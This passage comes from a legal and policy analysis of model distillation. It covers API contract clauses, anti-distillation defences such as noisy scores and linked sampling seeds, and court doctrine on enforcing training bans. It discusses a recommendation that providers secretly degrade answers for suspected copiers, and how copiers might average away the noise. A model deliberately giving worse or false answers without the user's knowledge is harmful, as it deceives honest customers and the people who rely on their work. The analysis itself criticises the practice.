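Withholding reasoning also makes a breach easier to prove. OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures", so a customer who tries to expose the hidden reasoning breaks the contract even if it never trains a model. The provider can find the attempt in its own log, whereas the customer holds the evidence of training.

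### Accounts, limits and resale

Providers can ban automated use in their consumer terms. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, a commentary from the intellectual property blog IPKat, notes that Anthropic's consumer terms ban both automated use and scraping. An API contract can't include either ban in that form, because the customer is buying automated access. High volume alone therefore doesn't breach the contract, and providers rely on quotas to cap it.

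OpenAI forbids customers from circumventing rate limits, configuring the service to avoid usage limits, or buying, selling or transferring API keys. It also requires accurate account information. Anthropic's usage policy bars automated account creation, opening a new account after a ban, and coordinating several accounts to avoid detection. It does not prohibit holding several accounts for ordinary reasons, such as billing two subsidiaries separately.

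A provider can enforce a quota without proving intent, but the quota applies to each account, so a customer with ten accounts has ten quotas. Identity checks let the provider recognise that one customer holds all ten. The contract then gives the provider grounds to act against all of them, even if every account is under a genuine name.

Anthropic's ban on resale is fairly recent. Its March 2024 terms for customers using Claude through Google's cloud barred competing products but did not mention resale, which D.4 now forbids without express approval. The usage policy also bans unauthorised proxies, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which software is sending them. Neither D.4 nor the usage policy specifies how much a deployer must add to be selling its own product rather than Anthropic's. The bookkeeping assistant, with its instructions and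 client records, is clearly the deployer's own product, while a bare text box that forwards anything a user types is much closer to resale.

The deployer is also responsible for what its users do. OpenAI and Anthropic's commercial terms both make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. OpenAI's customers also promise that they "will not, and will not permit End Users to" do anything the contract forbids. These clauses bind the deployer, but a bookkeeper who has signed up only with the deployer may have no contract with the provider.

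The deployer needs a flow-down clause, which repeats the provider's restrictions in the deployer's own terms, to have its own claim against a user who harvests answers. The deployer also needs to limit each user's requests itself, because the provider sees all the users' traffic under one account and can't set a limit for each user.

### Monitoring, information and suspension

A provider needs permission to read a customer's prompts and the model's answers. OpenAI may use customer content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, and Anthropic says in its usage policy that a safeguards team monitors for violations. For its "Covered Models", Anthropic may also keep and review prompts and answers, regardless of any promise of zero data retention.

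Permission to read prompts and answers is little help to a provider that has no access to them. According to Anthropic's service terms, the technology gives Anthropic no access to the prompts or answers of customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, except under the rules for Covered Models. A deployer that wanted to avoid its provider's attention could buy Claude through one of these cloud services, and only the cloud company would see the traffic.

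Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's standard API terms give the company a clear right to inspect how a customer uses its model's answers. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with "reasonable requests for information" about compliance with the usage policy, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. That policy contains the ban on training, so Anthropic can ask whether a customer has trained a model on Claude's answers, but the customer chooses what to send back. The audit reports in OpenAI's agreement cover OpenAI's own security and go to the customer. A negotiated contract could fill the largest gap in the standard terms by letting an independent auditor examine the customer's training records.

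Suspension requires much less evidence. Anthropic may suspend a customer that it "reasonably believes" has broken the restrictions. It promises only reasonable efforts to give notice and accepts no liability for the customer's losses. OpenAI's agreement permits suspension if the customer "violates" the agreement, which on its face requires an actual breach. The difference matters most to a deployer that has done nothing wrong, because Anthropic's wording may permit a mistaken suspension if the mistake was reasonable.

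### After the contract ends

The standard terms deal poorly with a customer who uses a model honestly for two years, closes the account and then trains a student model on the saved answers. Anthropic's list of sections that survive termination includes confidentiality, fees and limits on liability, but not D.4, the training ban. A general phrase preserves any provision that must survive "to fulfill its essential purpose", and Anthropic could argue that this covers D.4. OpenAI's list also omits its restrictions, although rights that have already accrued continue.

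The position is worse for Anthropic because D.4 forbids *accessing the service* to build a competitor, and this customer had no such plan while it had access. OpenAI forbids *using output* to develop a competing model, which covers the later training if the clause still binds the customer. A contract could remove that doubt by stating that the training restriction lasts for as long as the customer keeps the answers.

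Anthropic would also struggle to demand that the customer delete the prompts and answers. Its terms require each side to destroy the other's confidential information on request, but they class these as the customer's confidential information.

If a provider proves a breach, the standard terms may limit what it recovers. Anthropic caps each side's liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits, with no exception for breaches of D.4. A deployer that paid 42,000 dollars for a million exchanges and trained a rival model on them would owe at most another 42,000 dollars in damages, although Anthropic could still seek a court order to stop it. OpenAI's agreement permits claims for lost profits when a customer breaches its restrictions, and removes its liability cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

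The table sets each clause beside the technical control that it supports.

| Clause | Technical control | What only the clause covers | What only the control covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on answers, no competing model | Withheld reasoning, altered answers | Fine-tuning on the customer's own machines | Copiers who ignore the contract or never signed it |
| No reverse engineering | Withheld token probabilities | Methods that the provider has not anticipated | Recovery of internal values by an intruder |
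| No bypassing of safeguards or limits | Quotas and classifiers | Attempts that get through | Requests stopped before the model answers |
| No use of several accounts to avoid detection | Identity checks, linked randomness | A group of accounts under genuine names | Accounts under false names |
| No resale or proxies | Checks on keys and traffic patterns | Resale that looks like ordinary use | Resellers with no agreement |
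| Responsibility for end users | Limits for each user, run by the deployer | The deployer's liability for its users' acts | One user's harvesting inside a shared account |
| Consent to monitoring | Inference log | Permission to read the customer's text | Discovery of a suspicious pattern |
| Duty to supply information | Identity checks | The customer's purpose and its own records | False statements about who the customer is |
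| Suspension | Disabled key or reduced quota | Protection from the customer's claim for losses | An immediate end to further answers |
| Survival after termination | None | Answers that the customer has already saved | Nothing |

### Two defences that change the answers

Providers can also alter the answers their models give. In 2026, researchers proposed two ways to do this, with opposite choices about who should bear the burden.

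Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, add random noise to the scores that a model returns, but only for accounts that a detector has flagged. Suppose a model gives each of *K* possible answers a score *z*. Caliber returns

*z*′ = *z* + *ε*,

where *ε* is drawn afresh for each score from a normal distribution with variance *σ*². The same amount of noise can ruin one model's scores and barely affect another's, so the method measures it against *S*, the median gap between a model's highest and second-highest scores. The normalised noise is *v* = *σ*²/*S*². Wang and colleagues found that accuracy falls along a similar curve as *v* rises, for models of very different designs. A provider can therefore choose how far accuracy should drop and read off the noise required.

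They tested the method on more than thirty combinations of models and datasets. When they fitted the curve to each model separately, accuracy missed the target by 0.6 to 1.4 per cent on average. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, normally answers 71.6 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When the target was four-fifths of that, or about 57 per cent, it missed by a tenth of one per cent. Student models trained on the noisy scores generally showed the intended loss.

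A copier can try to cancel the noise by asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the scores. With *M* repetitions the remaining noise is at least *v*/*M*, so cutting it to a tenth takes at least ten queries per question. At the 50,000 requests a day assumed earlier for an established business, a million questions would then take 200 days instead of 20. The provider can also fix the noise for each input, so repeated questions return identical scores and averaging doesn't reduce the noise. Wang and colleagues limit this result to recovering the scores for one input. They leave open how many queries a whole extraction would need, where a copier learns from many inputs together.

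Caliber's relevance to deployers is also limited because its tests measured how well models choose among fixed options, such as image labels or multiple-choice answers. A bookkeeping firm receives paragraphs of text, and good multiple-choice results don't establish how the method would affect a written explanation of a tax rule.

Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling, the defence from Diao and colleagues that gives different accounts the same random seeds, does not require the provider to suspect any account. In its full version, the provider groups prompts by meaning and counts how many prompts each account has sent from each group. A secret function turns the group and the count into the seed for the answer. If two firms each ask their third question about deducting a laptop, the model uses the same seed for both, so someone who secretly controls both accounts gets two similar answers.

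In the language experiments, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters taught three students of 7 or 8 billion. The students did worse on math and programming tests than they would have with ordinary sampling. Experiments with image models showed a similar effect when the queries were spread over 50 accounts.

An honest customer with one account loses nothing. A company whose subsidiaries hold separate accounts might notice more repetition if it pooled their answers, but no individual answer would be worse. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the simplest version reduces variety across accounts and suggest mixing shared and independent randomness to restore some of it.

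Like linked seeds, Caliber is weak against a deployer that copies the model through a single account, because Caliber acts only after a detector has flagged that account.

### Altering a suspected customer's answers

In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend something close to Caliber. They urge American AI companies to improve detection, including by checking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance; to share intelligence with other model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators; and to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, so that they gain less from what they collect.

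Giving a suspected copier slightly worse answers has clear advantages for a provider over closing the account. A copier will open another account if the first is closed, but may spend months training on the worse answers. Wang and colleagues add that a mistaken flag "perturbs rather than bans", so a provider can flag accounts more freely than if each flag led to a suspension.

That last argument is weak. A deployer that loses its account knows at once, can complain and can switch to another provider. If its answers silently get worse, it keeps paying, and its users keep relying on what they read. If a provider with 20,000 honest business customers wrongly flagged one in a thousand, twenty businesses would receive degraded answers, and flagging more freely would raise that number. If the bookkeeping firm were among them, the errors could end up in the tax returns of people who had never heard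 of the provider. Anthropic's usage policy treats tax advice to individuals as a high-risk use that a qualified person must review.

The standard contracts don't clearly permit a provider to give deliberately wrong answers. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and does not warrant that answers are accurate, but a customer who accepts the risk of accidental errors has not clearly agreed to deliberate ones. In an earlier version of its usage policy, which ConductAtlas preserves, Anthropic said it might "block or modify model outputs" when inputs broke the rules. The current policy has "block or limit certain outputs" instead. Limiting an answer could mean shortening it or leaving out the reasoning, but the word doesn't naturally describe making the answer wrong.

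OpenAI warrants that its services will materially match their documentation when customers use them in accordance with the agreement. If OpenAI secretly degraded the model for a customer it wrongly suspected of copying, that customer could claim a breach of this warranty. A customer who was in fact copying the model would have lost the warranty's protection by breaking the agreement.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was developing safeguards to make its answers less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Withholding full reasoning from everyone largely meets that standard, but if a provider alters its answers to customers it suspects of distillation, it meets the standard only if it never suspects a legitimate one.

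A contract that allowed such alterations would need to disclose at least that the provider may degrade service for accounts it suspects, and which features it may degrade. Less detailed scores, slower responses and shorter explanations are tolerable if the customer has agreed to them, but false statements in the answers are not, because the customer can't guard against them. The contract should also require the provider to notify the customer once an investigation ends, and to give a refund if the suspicion proves wrong. It doesn't need to reveal how detection works or which accounts are under suspicion.

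According to the agencies' own advisory, the Chinese companies already use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures. This weakens the objection providers might raise that any disclosure would alert copiers. Honest customers are the most likely to miss a subtle change because they have no reason to look for it.

### Five ordinary uses of saved answers

Many things deployers do with a model's answers resemble extraction. For example, the bookkeeping firm might run regression benchmarks, resending the same 2,000 tax questions whenever it changes its instructions to the model to check that the answers are still correct. The firm isn't training a model or building a competing product, so neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's restrictions forbid this. But it sends thousands of similar automated requests and stores the answers.

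KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), from a German site for IT professionals, describes a possible case of mistaken suspicion. On 24 November an anonymous user on the forum Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The user said the company trained no models and that its regression benchmarks might have caused the alarm. Nobody has verified the story. The user did not publish Anthropic's message, and several commenters thought a leaked API key was a more likely cause. If the account is accurate, a 24-hour deadline is hard to reconcile with the "reasonable requests" that Anthropic's terms allow. KIberblick advises deployers to use separate keys for testing and live traffic, and to record what each test was for.

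Caching is even safer for the firm, which saves the answer about the laptop and shows it to the next bookkeeper who asks the same thing, to avoid paying for another request. The firm owns the answer, and D.4 doesn't restrict how long it may keep or display it. OpenAI forbids customers to extract data "other than as permitted through the Services", but saving an answer that the API delivered in the normal way hardly counts as such extraction. However, the cache is exactly the collection of answers that someone copying the model would need, and the contract gives the provider no right to limit its size.

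The wording is much less clear if the firm trains a small internal classifier, for example by having the model label 20,000 questions as payroll, sales tax or deductions and then training a simple program on those labels to do the sorting. OpenAI's earlier business terms expressly allowed such classifiers if the customer did not distribute them to third parties, and the 2025 agreement still refers to a "Permitted Exception". Anthropic's documents conflict. D.4 permits the classifier because it does not compete with Claude. *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, an Anthropic help page, lists content categorisation among the permitted uses but prohibits "using Outputs as training targets", which is how one trains a classifier on a model's labels. The usage policy requires prior authorisation for training any model.

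The firm could reasonably argue that the help page is the authorisation, but a cautious lawyer would ask Anthropic for written permission. The only explicit exception in Anthropic's contract documents covers customers who train through its own fine-tuning service.

When the firm uses Claude to grade another model, whether the contract forbids it depends on how the firm uses the grades. It might compare two providers' models and buy the better one, without training or building anything. If it uses the grades to train its own model to produce answers Claude rates highly, it is using outputs for training even though it never copies a sentence. An intermediate case is a developer that grades a rival model during development but keeps the grades out of its training data. OpenAI's word "develop" could cover that, but a ban on "training" probably would not.

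In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, as Gülen (2025) reported, after OpenAI had reportedly connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with its own models in coding, writing and safety. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, but said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety work. So it accepted comparison, even by a direct competitor, but objected to the use of its tools to help build the competing product.

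Finally, the firm might sell its saved exchanges. D.4 lets it sell them to a publisher that wants sample questions for a bookkeeping textbook, since the firm owns the answers and isn't selling access to Claude. Selling them to a company that wants to train a rival to Claude would breach D.4, which also forbids customers to "support any third party's attempt" at the prohibited conduct. OpenAI's restrictions contain no equivalent phrase. They forbid the customer and its end users to develop competing models with the output, but a company that buys the data is neither a customer nor an end user, and the firm that sells it isn't developing a model. OpenAI could close this gap by requiring customers who pass on answers to impose the same training ban on whoever receives them.

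## Whether a court would enforce the prohibition

Suppose the provider discovers that the bookkeeping firm has trained a rival model on its saved answers, and sues under the clause that forbids this. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that American courts would enforce the clause. They argue that a provider probably has no copyright in its model's answers and must therefore rely on the contract. Federal copyright law may then override the contract because it serves as a substitute for copyright, and courts have separate reasons to distrust a promise not to compete.

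No court appears to have ruled on a provider's ban on using its model's outputs for training, so both sides rely on cases about telephone listings, song lyrics and social media posts.

### What the provider owns

A copyright owner can attach conditions to its permission to copy a work and can often sue for infringement when someone breaks them. Software companies enforce many licences this way. Henderson and Lemley find little copyright protection that would let AI providers do the same.

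The text of the answers is the most obvious thing in which a provider might claim copyright. The US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produced without a human's creative control. Its 2023 guidance compares a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, because the system decides how to carry them out. If a prompt is creative enough for copyright, the rights belong to the person who wrote it. Providers' terms in any case give the customer whatever rights the provider has in the answers.

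The model's weights are no better protected. A training program sets them, and no developer chooses the individual numbers. American copyright also excludes processes and methods of operation, and Henderson and Lemley think that description fits weights. They distinguish weights from a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, which courts do protect. Object code is a translation of text that a programmer wrote, and they argue that nobody wrote the weights.

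For distillation this may not matter, because the copier never sees the weights. The provider would have to argue that every answer is an adaptation of them, as Variant's *License to Distill* points out. (Variant is an investment firm that regards distillation as a useful check on the largest AI companies.)

The training data belongs mostly to other people, and the model's answers don't reproduce the provider's selection of it. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs the model, but someone extracting the model doesn't need that software.

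### How copyright law can override a contract

Contract law in the United States is mainly state law, which federal law can displace, or "preempt". Section 301(a) of the Copyright Act preempts a state-law right if it concerns the kind of material copyright covers, such as writing or pictures, and is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to reproduce or adapt a work.

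Material can meet the first condition even if nobody owns a copyright in it. Copyright law leaves facts free for everyone to use by design, and a state that let someone own them would defeat that design. No court has decided whether machine-written text meets the condition, but Henderson and Lemley expect that it does, because the facts in a written work do. In 2004, the Eleventh Circuit held in *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* that ideas fall entirely outside the subject matter of copyright, but Henderson and Lemley dismiss that decision as an outlier. A provider could try to rely on it by arguing that the copier took the model's skill rather than its text.

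Courts disagree more openly about the second condition. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold telephone listings on disc under a licence that barred commercial use, and a buyer resold the listings online. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence. Judge Easterbrook reasoned that "a simple two-party contract" is not equivalent to a copyright, because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. On this view, copyright law almost never displaces a contract. *ProCD* is still the law in the Seventh Circuit, and many courts elsewhere follow it.

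The Second Circuit took the opposite approach in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, and its terms forbade copying them. It accused Google of displaying its transcriptions in search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and Google said it had paid those who did. The court held that copyright law preempted the contract claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction and adaptation. Henderson and Lemley call the case "almost exactly the same scenario" as distillation. The decision is an unpublished order that does not bind later panels, although the Second Circuit had reasoned similarly in a published case in 2019. The Supreme Court declined to review *Genius* in 2023, leaving the circuits divided. Henderson and Lemley say the Sixth Circuit, and perhaps the Ninth, sides with the Second.

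The comparison with *Genius* is imperfect. Genius objected to the copying and display of its text, whereas the bookkeeping firm may copy and display its answers as often as it likes but may not train on them. Henderson and Lemley would reply that copyright owners also have the right to control what people make from a text.

Under a second form, conflict preemption, a state-law claim fails if enforcing it would obstruct the purposes of federal law, whether or not the two conditions are met. Judge Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, applied it in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had collected public posts from the social network X and sold them. X sued for breach of its terms, although its users owned the posts and had given X only a non-exclusive licence. Alsup found that X was claiming a right to exclude others that it didn't have, and that its terms would override the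 public's right of fair use and restrict material Congress had left free. He dismissed the claims based on scraping and selling data.

Henderson and Lemley think all three objections apply to a training ban. The provider tells customers that they own the answers but forbids them to train models on those answers, even though it trained its own model in roughly the same way on other people's writing. Even courts that follow *ProCD* could accept this argument, because the Seventh Circuit did not discuss conflict preemption in that case.

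But a trial judge's ruling binds no other court, and in November 2024 the *X Corp.* court let X proceed with an amended claim that the scraping had caused server failures. Henderson and Lemley say only that conflict preemption could decide AI cases if other courts adopt Alsup's reasoning.

A more recent decision favours enforcing terms. Reddit sued Anthropic for scraping its site in breach of its user agreement, and Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. Variant reports that in March 2026 the federal court held that none of the claims was preempted for the purpose of that move, and returned the case to state court. A provider suing its customer could cite this ruling, although if the provider were Anthropic, the customer could cite Anthropic's own argument in response.

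### Why a deployer's contract may survive

A dispute with a deployer differs from *X Corp.*, where Judge Alsup objected to "a massive regime of adhesive terms" imposed on hundreds of millions of people. He said he was not concerned with "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". If a bank's lawyers spend a month negotiating with a provider and accept a training ban in return for a lower price, the ban affects only the bank, so it looks much less like a private copyright law.

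The bookkeeping firm falls between the bank and a user of X. It is a business and pays for an account, but it clicked to accept terms it could not change. That click is probably enough to form a contract, since the Ninth Circuit enforces terms a user must actively accept, though not terms merely posted on a site. It is harder to show that anyone bargained over the terms. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) surveyed 86 generative AI tools. All 86 had online terms, and the overwhelming majority let the provider, but not the user, change the terms at any time. A customer could use this to argue that its contract was not an arm's-length bargain, even though both parties were companies.

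Henderson and Lemley concede that some terms may well be enforceable against someone who made an agreement with the provider, especially in the Seventh Circuit. They are most doubtful about enforcement against people who have no agreement with the provider and people who download openly released models. A deployer has made an agreement, so a provider would have a better chance of enforcing its terms against a deployer than against almost any other defendant.

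The provider could also argue that its clause restricts use rather than copying. Many courts let a state-law claim proceed if it requires an element that copyright lacks and that element changes the nature of the claim. Requiring proof of knowledge or intent does not change it enough. A promise to pay usually does, and a ban on using a model to impersonate real people might, because it protects privacy. A training ban is a harder case because, although it limits a use, its purpose is to stop others from making something new out of text, which is close to what copyright does.

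Variant expects clauses about how a customer behaves to fare much better in court than the training ban. These clauses require customers to give accurate account information, keep credentials private and leave protective measures alone. They help a provider against someone who used false accounts, but a deployer that signed up honestly and asked ordinary questions has broken none of them. The provider must also show harm from the forbidden access itself. In *X Corp.* the court accepted that Bright Data was bound by X's terms, but dismissed the contract claim because the only harm X alleged came from the copying and sale of data.

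### The promise not to compete

Even if a contract is not preempted, it may still be unenforceable because it restrains competition. American companies are largely free to refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are warier of a company that sells to everyone on condition that no buyer competes with it. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a federal judge refused to dismiss a complaint that LinkedIn gave better API access to companies that agreed not to compete with it. Henderson and Lemley add that California voids non-compete agreements as a matter of public policy, and that states which permit them require limits on time and territory, which providers' terms do not contain.

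California's rule against restraints of trade is less strict for contracts between businesses. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the state's Supreme Court held that a restraint in such a contract is void only if its effect on competition is unreasonable. A customer would find that difficult to prove against an AI company that has several competitors.

These objections are strongest against the broadest wording. A clause that covers even the firm's own bookkeeping software is hard to defend, but a ban limited to training a rival general-purpose model on the API's outputs still lets the firm compete in any other way, including by training on its own data.

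Henderson and Lemley also accuse providers of hypocrisy for defending their own training on other people's work as fair use while forbidding others to train on theirs. This argument might well sway a judge, but it doesn't defeat the contract by itself. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, and a company can ordinarily promise not to do something the law would otherwise allow.

### Suspension without a court

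A provider that runs its model on its own servers can enforce the contract by closing the customer's account, without first proving a breach in court. A customer that thinks the closure is wrong has to sue. Preemption offers the customer little help, because a ruling that the provider can't collect damages for training on the model's outputs would not oblige it to keep the account open.

Fastcase, a legal publisher, licensed its database of court decisions to the legal technology company Alexi in 2021. It later accused Alexi of training an AI product on the database and becoming a competitor. According to the complaint, as described in Law360's *Legal Publisher Says AI Firm Made Improper Use Of Database* (2025), the licence allowed only internal research by Alexi's staff attorneys. Alexi denied any breach and said the agreement was never meant to keep the data out of its generative AI product.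 Fastcase terminated the licence and sued on 26 November 2025. Two weeks later, according to the law firm Proskauer, Alexi asked the court for an emergency order restoring the relationship.

The case concerns licensed data rather than a model's answers, but the customer's position was closely parallel to a deployer's. The customer needed the supply to run its product, so it had to ask for urgent relief before the merits were decided. A deployer in that position has a strong reason to settle, even if it would eventually win.

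### Trade secrets in the United States

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. It punishes people who acquire a secret by "improper means", such as theft or misrepresentation. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act excludes reverse engineering from improper means, so someone who buys a product honestly may take it apart and learn how it works.

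An honest deployer could rely on that rule, although Henderson and Lemley are unsure whether training on a model's answers counts as reverse engineering in the traditional sense. They think the term fits better when someone works out a model's internal values, as Carlini and colleagues did with the last layers of OpenAI's models. The rule helps a company much less if it lied to get its accounts. Variant notes that at least one federal appeals court has treated it as improper to gather data with bots on a scale nobody could manage by hand, even though each item was publicly viewable.

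The provider's larger problem is identifying the secret. Its weights and training methods are secret, but the deployer receives only answers, which it may show to anyone. The provider would have to argue that a large enough collection of answers can substitute for the weights and methods behind them, and no court has accepted that argument.

Hidden reasoning has a stronger claim to trade secret protection than ordinary answers, because providers such as Anthropic encrypt it and block attempts to expose it. Courts require secrecy measures to be reasonable, not perfect, and encryption, account bans and confidentiality clauses all count in the provider's favour. A negotiated contract can also designate particular information about the model as confidential. Standard terms can weaken the provider's claim over ordinary answers. Anthropic's terms, for example, class those answers as the *customer's*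 confidential information.

Courts disagree about whether a contract can take away the right to reverse engineer. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), the Fifth Circuit struck down a state law that enforced licence terms against decompiling software (turning a program back into readable code). In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a divided Federal Circuit enforced a contractual ban on reverse engineering. Henderson and Lemley argue that standard terms shouldn't be able to ban reverse engineering, because trade secret law avoids federal preemption partly by allowing it. According to Variant, most courts have nevertheless declined to void such bans.

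### The European rule

The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive defines a trade secret in almost the same way, but gives contracts a more explicit role. Article 3 permits people to observe, study and test a product that is publicly available, or one they lawfully possess with no valid duty to limit what they learn from it. According to the directive's preamble, parties may agree to exclude reverse engineering, although national law can restrict such agreements. Article 4 makes it unlawful to use a secret in breach of a contractual duty to limit its use.

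A valid clause can therefore turn a lawful study of the product into a trade secret violation, though it is far less certain that a clause has this effect under the American statute. How this applies to an API is unsettled. A deployer never possesses the model, and if a model open to any paying customer is "publicly available", the permission to study it may apply regardless of the contract. The provider would still have to identify a secret in the model's answers.

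European copyright law is also less likely to override contracts. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), Ryanair's terms forbade website visitors to extract its flight data for commercial use. The EU's Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects a database, the EU's Database Directive doesn't stop the owner from restricting its use by contract. This holding is nearly the reverse of *Genius*, so a provider would have a better chance of enforcing a training ban in Europe, subject to national contract and competition law.

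### Hacking, circumvention and other claims

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Many courts once applied it to anyone who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court ended that in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people with lawful access don't exceed it merely by misusing information they are allowed to obtain. A deployer that trains a model on answers it paid for has therefore probably not violated the CFAA.

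If the provider closes the account and the firm returns under a false name, a court may treat the return as access without authorisation, as courts have in scraping cases after a ban. The provider must then show at least 5,000 dollars of loss. Some courts count the cost of investigating the intrusion and strengthening the system, while others require harm to the computers themselves. Some plaintiffs have proved unauthorised access but lost because they could not show the required loss.

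Some scholars think the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could apply to coaxing a model into revealing something it should withhold. Henderson and Lemley consider that a stretch, because the user has only asked questions and has not stolen a password or broken into a closed part of the system.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. A provider might compare its encryption of hidden reasoning to such a lock. The encryption is a real barrier, but the text it hides was written by a machine and probably isn't copyrighted, in which case the Act wouldn't protect it. In 2024, the Copyright Office took the view that bypassing a model's guardrails is not circumvention under the Act.

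Two older claims depend on how the copier behaved. Trespass to chattels, or interference with someone's property, generally requires damage to the servers or a loss of their use, and a customer's paid requests cause neither. Unjust enrichment, a claim for a benefit unfairly gained, tends to fail when copying is the only unfair conduct. Reddit's unjust enrichment claim against Anthropic survived because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had bypassed safeguards and made misrepresentations.

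### Buyers who never signed

A contract binds only the parties to it. If the bookkeeping firm sells its saved exchanges to an AI developer, the developer has promised the provider nothing. A copyright would have bound the developer too, since it holds against everyone.

Courts occasionally enforce a restriction against the next owner of an object or a piece of software. Henderson and Lemley don't think they could do so for answers, which carry no notice of the restriction and probably aren't the provider's property. The provider might sue the firm instead, if its terms forbid helping others to build a competitor, as Anthropic's do. But the firm may be small, and the developer would keep its model. To hold the developer liable, the provider would have to show that it had acted together with the firm, for instance by choosing the questions.

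SenseTime's purchase of Claude conversations from data vendors follows this pattern. Variant describes a longer chain, in which American companies train on openly released Chinese models that may contain distilled material. These companies do not need to use Anthropic's systems. Variant cites Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, as an example of distillation from such models.

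EU law can reach somewhat further. Under the Trade Secrets Directive, a buyer acts unlawfully if it knew, or should have known, that the seller had obtained or disclosed a secret unlawfully. This rule applies only if the model's answers contain a trade secret.

### What the provider could recover

Damages for breach of contract aim to put the provider where it would have been if the customer had kept its promise. Suppose the firm pays 42,000 dollars a year for answers that cost the provider 30,000 to produce, then trains a replacement and leaves two years earlier than it would have otherwise. The provider has lost 24,000 dollars of profit, which is less than its lawyers would charge. The firm could also argue that it would have switched to a cheap open model anyway, in which case the provider has lost nothing.

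Anthropic's standard terms exclude damages for lost profits. A large rival that won thousands of customers with a distilled model would do far more harm, but the provider would have to show which of the rival's sales came from the provider's answers and which came from the rival's own work. Henderson and Lemley expect damages to be hard to establish and unlikely to protect what providers care about.

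The copier's savings are often a more useful measure of damages than the provider's losses. The Defend Trade Secrets Act allows a court to award the copier's unjust gains, or a reasonable royalty if neither the gains nor the losses can be proved. The EU Trade Secrets Directive also takes unfair profits into account and allows a lump sum based on royalties. Both laws apply only if the model's answers contained a trade secret, which is doubtful.

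Most providers would value an order to stop using the student model, or to delete it, more than money. Fastcase has asked for the destruction of Alexi's trained data and model weights, along with damages and the surrender of profits, according to LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*. A provider that sought destruction would first have to prove what the student model was trained on.

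The dispute might go to arbitration and never reach a judge. Newman and Sawicki found arbitration clauses in the terms of 51 per cent of the tools they surveyed, many with an exception for intellectual property disputes. A provider that used the exception to sue in court would be describing its claim as one about intellectual property, which would help the customer argue that the claim is preempted.

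### Lawsuits up to December 2026

When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, no AI company had sued anyone for damages or a court order over a breach of its terms of use. They knew only of account suspensions and threats. As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have sued over distillation either. Anthropic has publicly accused several Chinese companies, but Gizmodo observes that the accusations were of breaking its terms of service rather than of anything definitively illegal. There could also be private settlements or arbitrations that have not been made public.

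The companies accused so far are poor targets for a lawsuit. Variant thinks Anthropic would have strong claims against those that used false accounts, but little prospect of collecting on a judgment in China.

Winning could also hurt providers in other cases. Many websites now forbid AI training in their terms, and a ruling that such terms are enforceable would help those websites against AI companies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a court accepted that training on books was fair use before Anthropic settled the authors' piracy claims for 1.5 billion dollars. If Anthropic argued for narrowing fair use against a distiller, plaintiffs could use the same argument against Anthropic in the next lawsuit over training.

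*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* supports providers on fair use. As Variant notes, the court rejected a fair use defence from a startup that had copied Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal research tool. But Westlaw's owner had a copyright to enforce because people wrote those summaries, and a provider probably has no copyright in text its model generates.

The risk of a bad precedent might explain the absence of suits against deployers, particularly when the provider can close the account instead. The difficulty of collecting a judgment doesn't explain it, because an American deployer is within reach of the courts and has agreed to the contract.

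### The White House memorandum and the bills in Congress

The federal government has concentrated on foreign companies. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which its director, Michael Kratsios, accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the memorandum's four commitments, which are to share information about the campaigns with American AI companies, help those companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable". None of these commitments gives a provider a new claim in court.

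A presidential memorandum on military AI followed in June. It directs defence and intelligence officials to work with willing companies to protect advanced models from theft and replication, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

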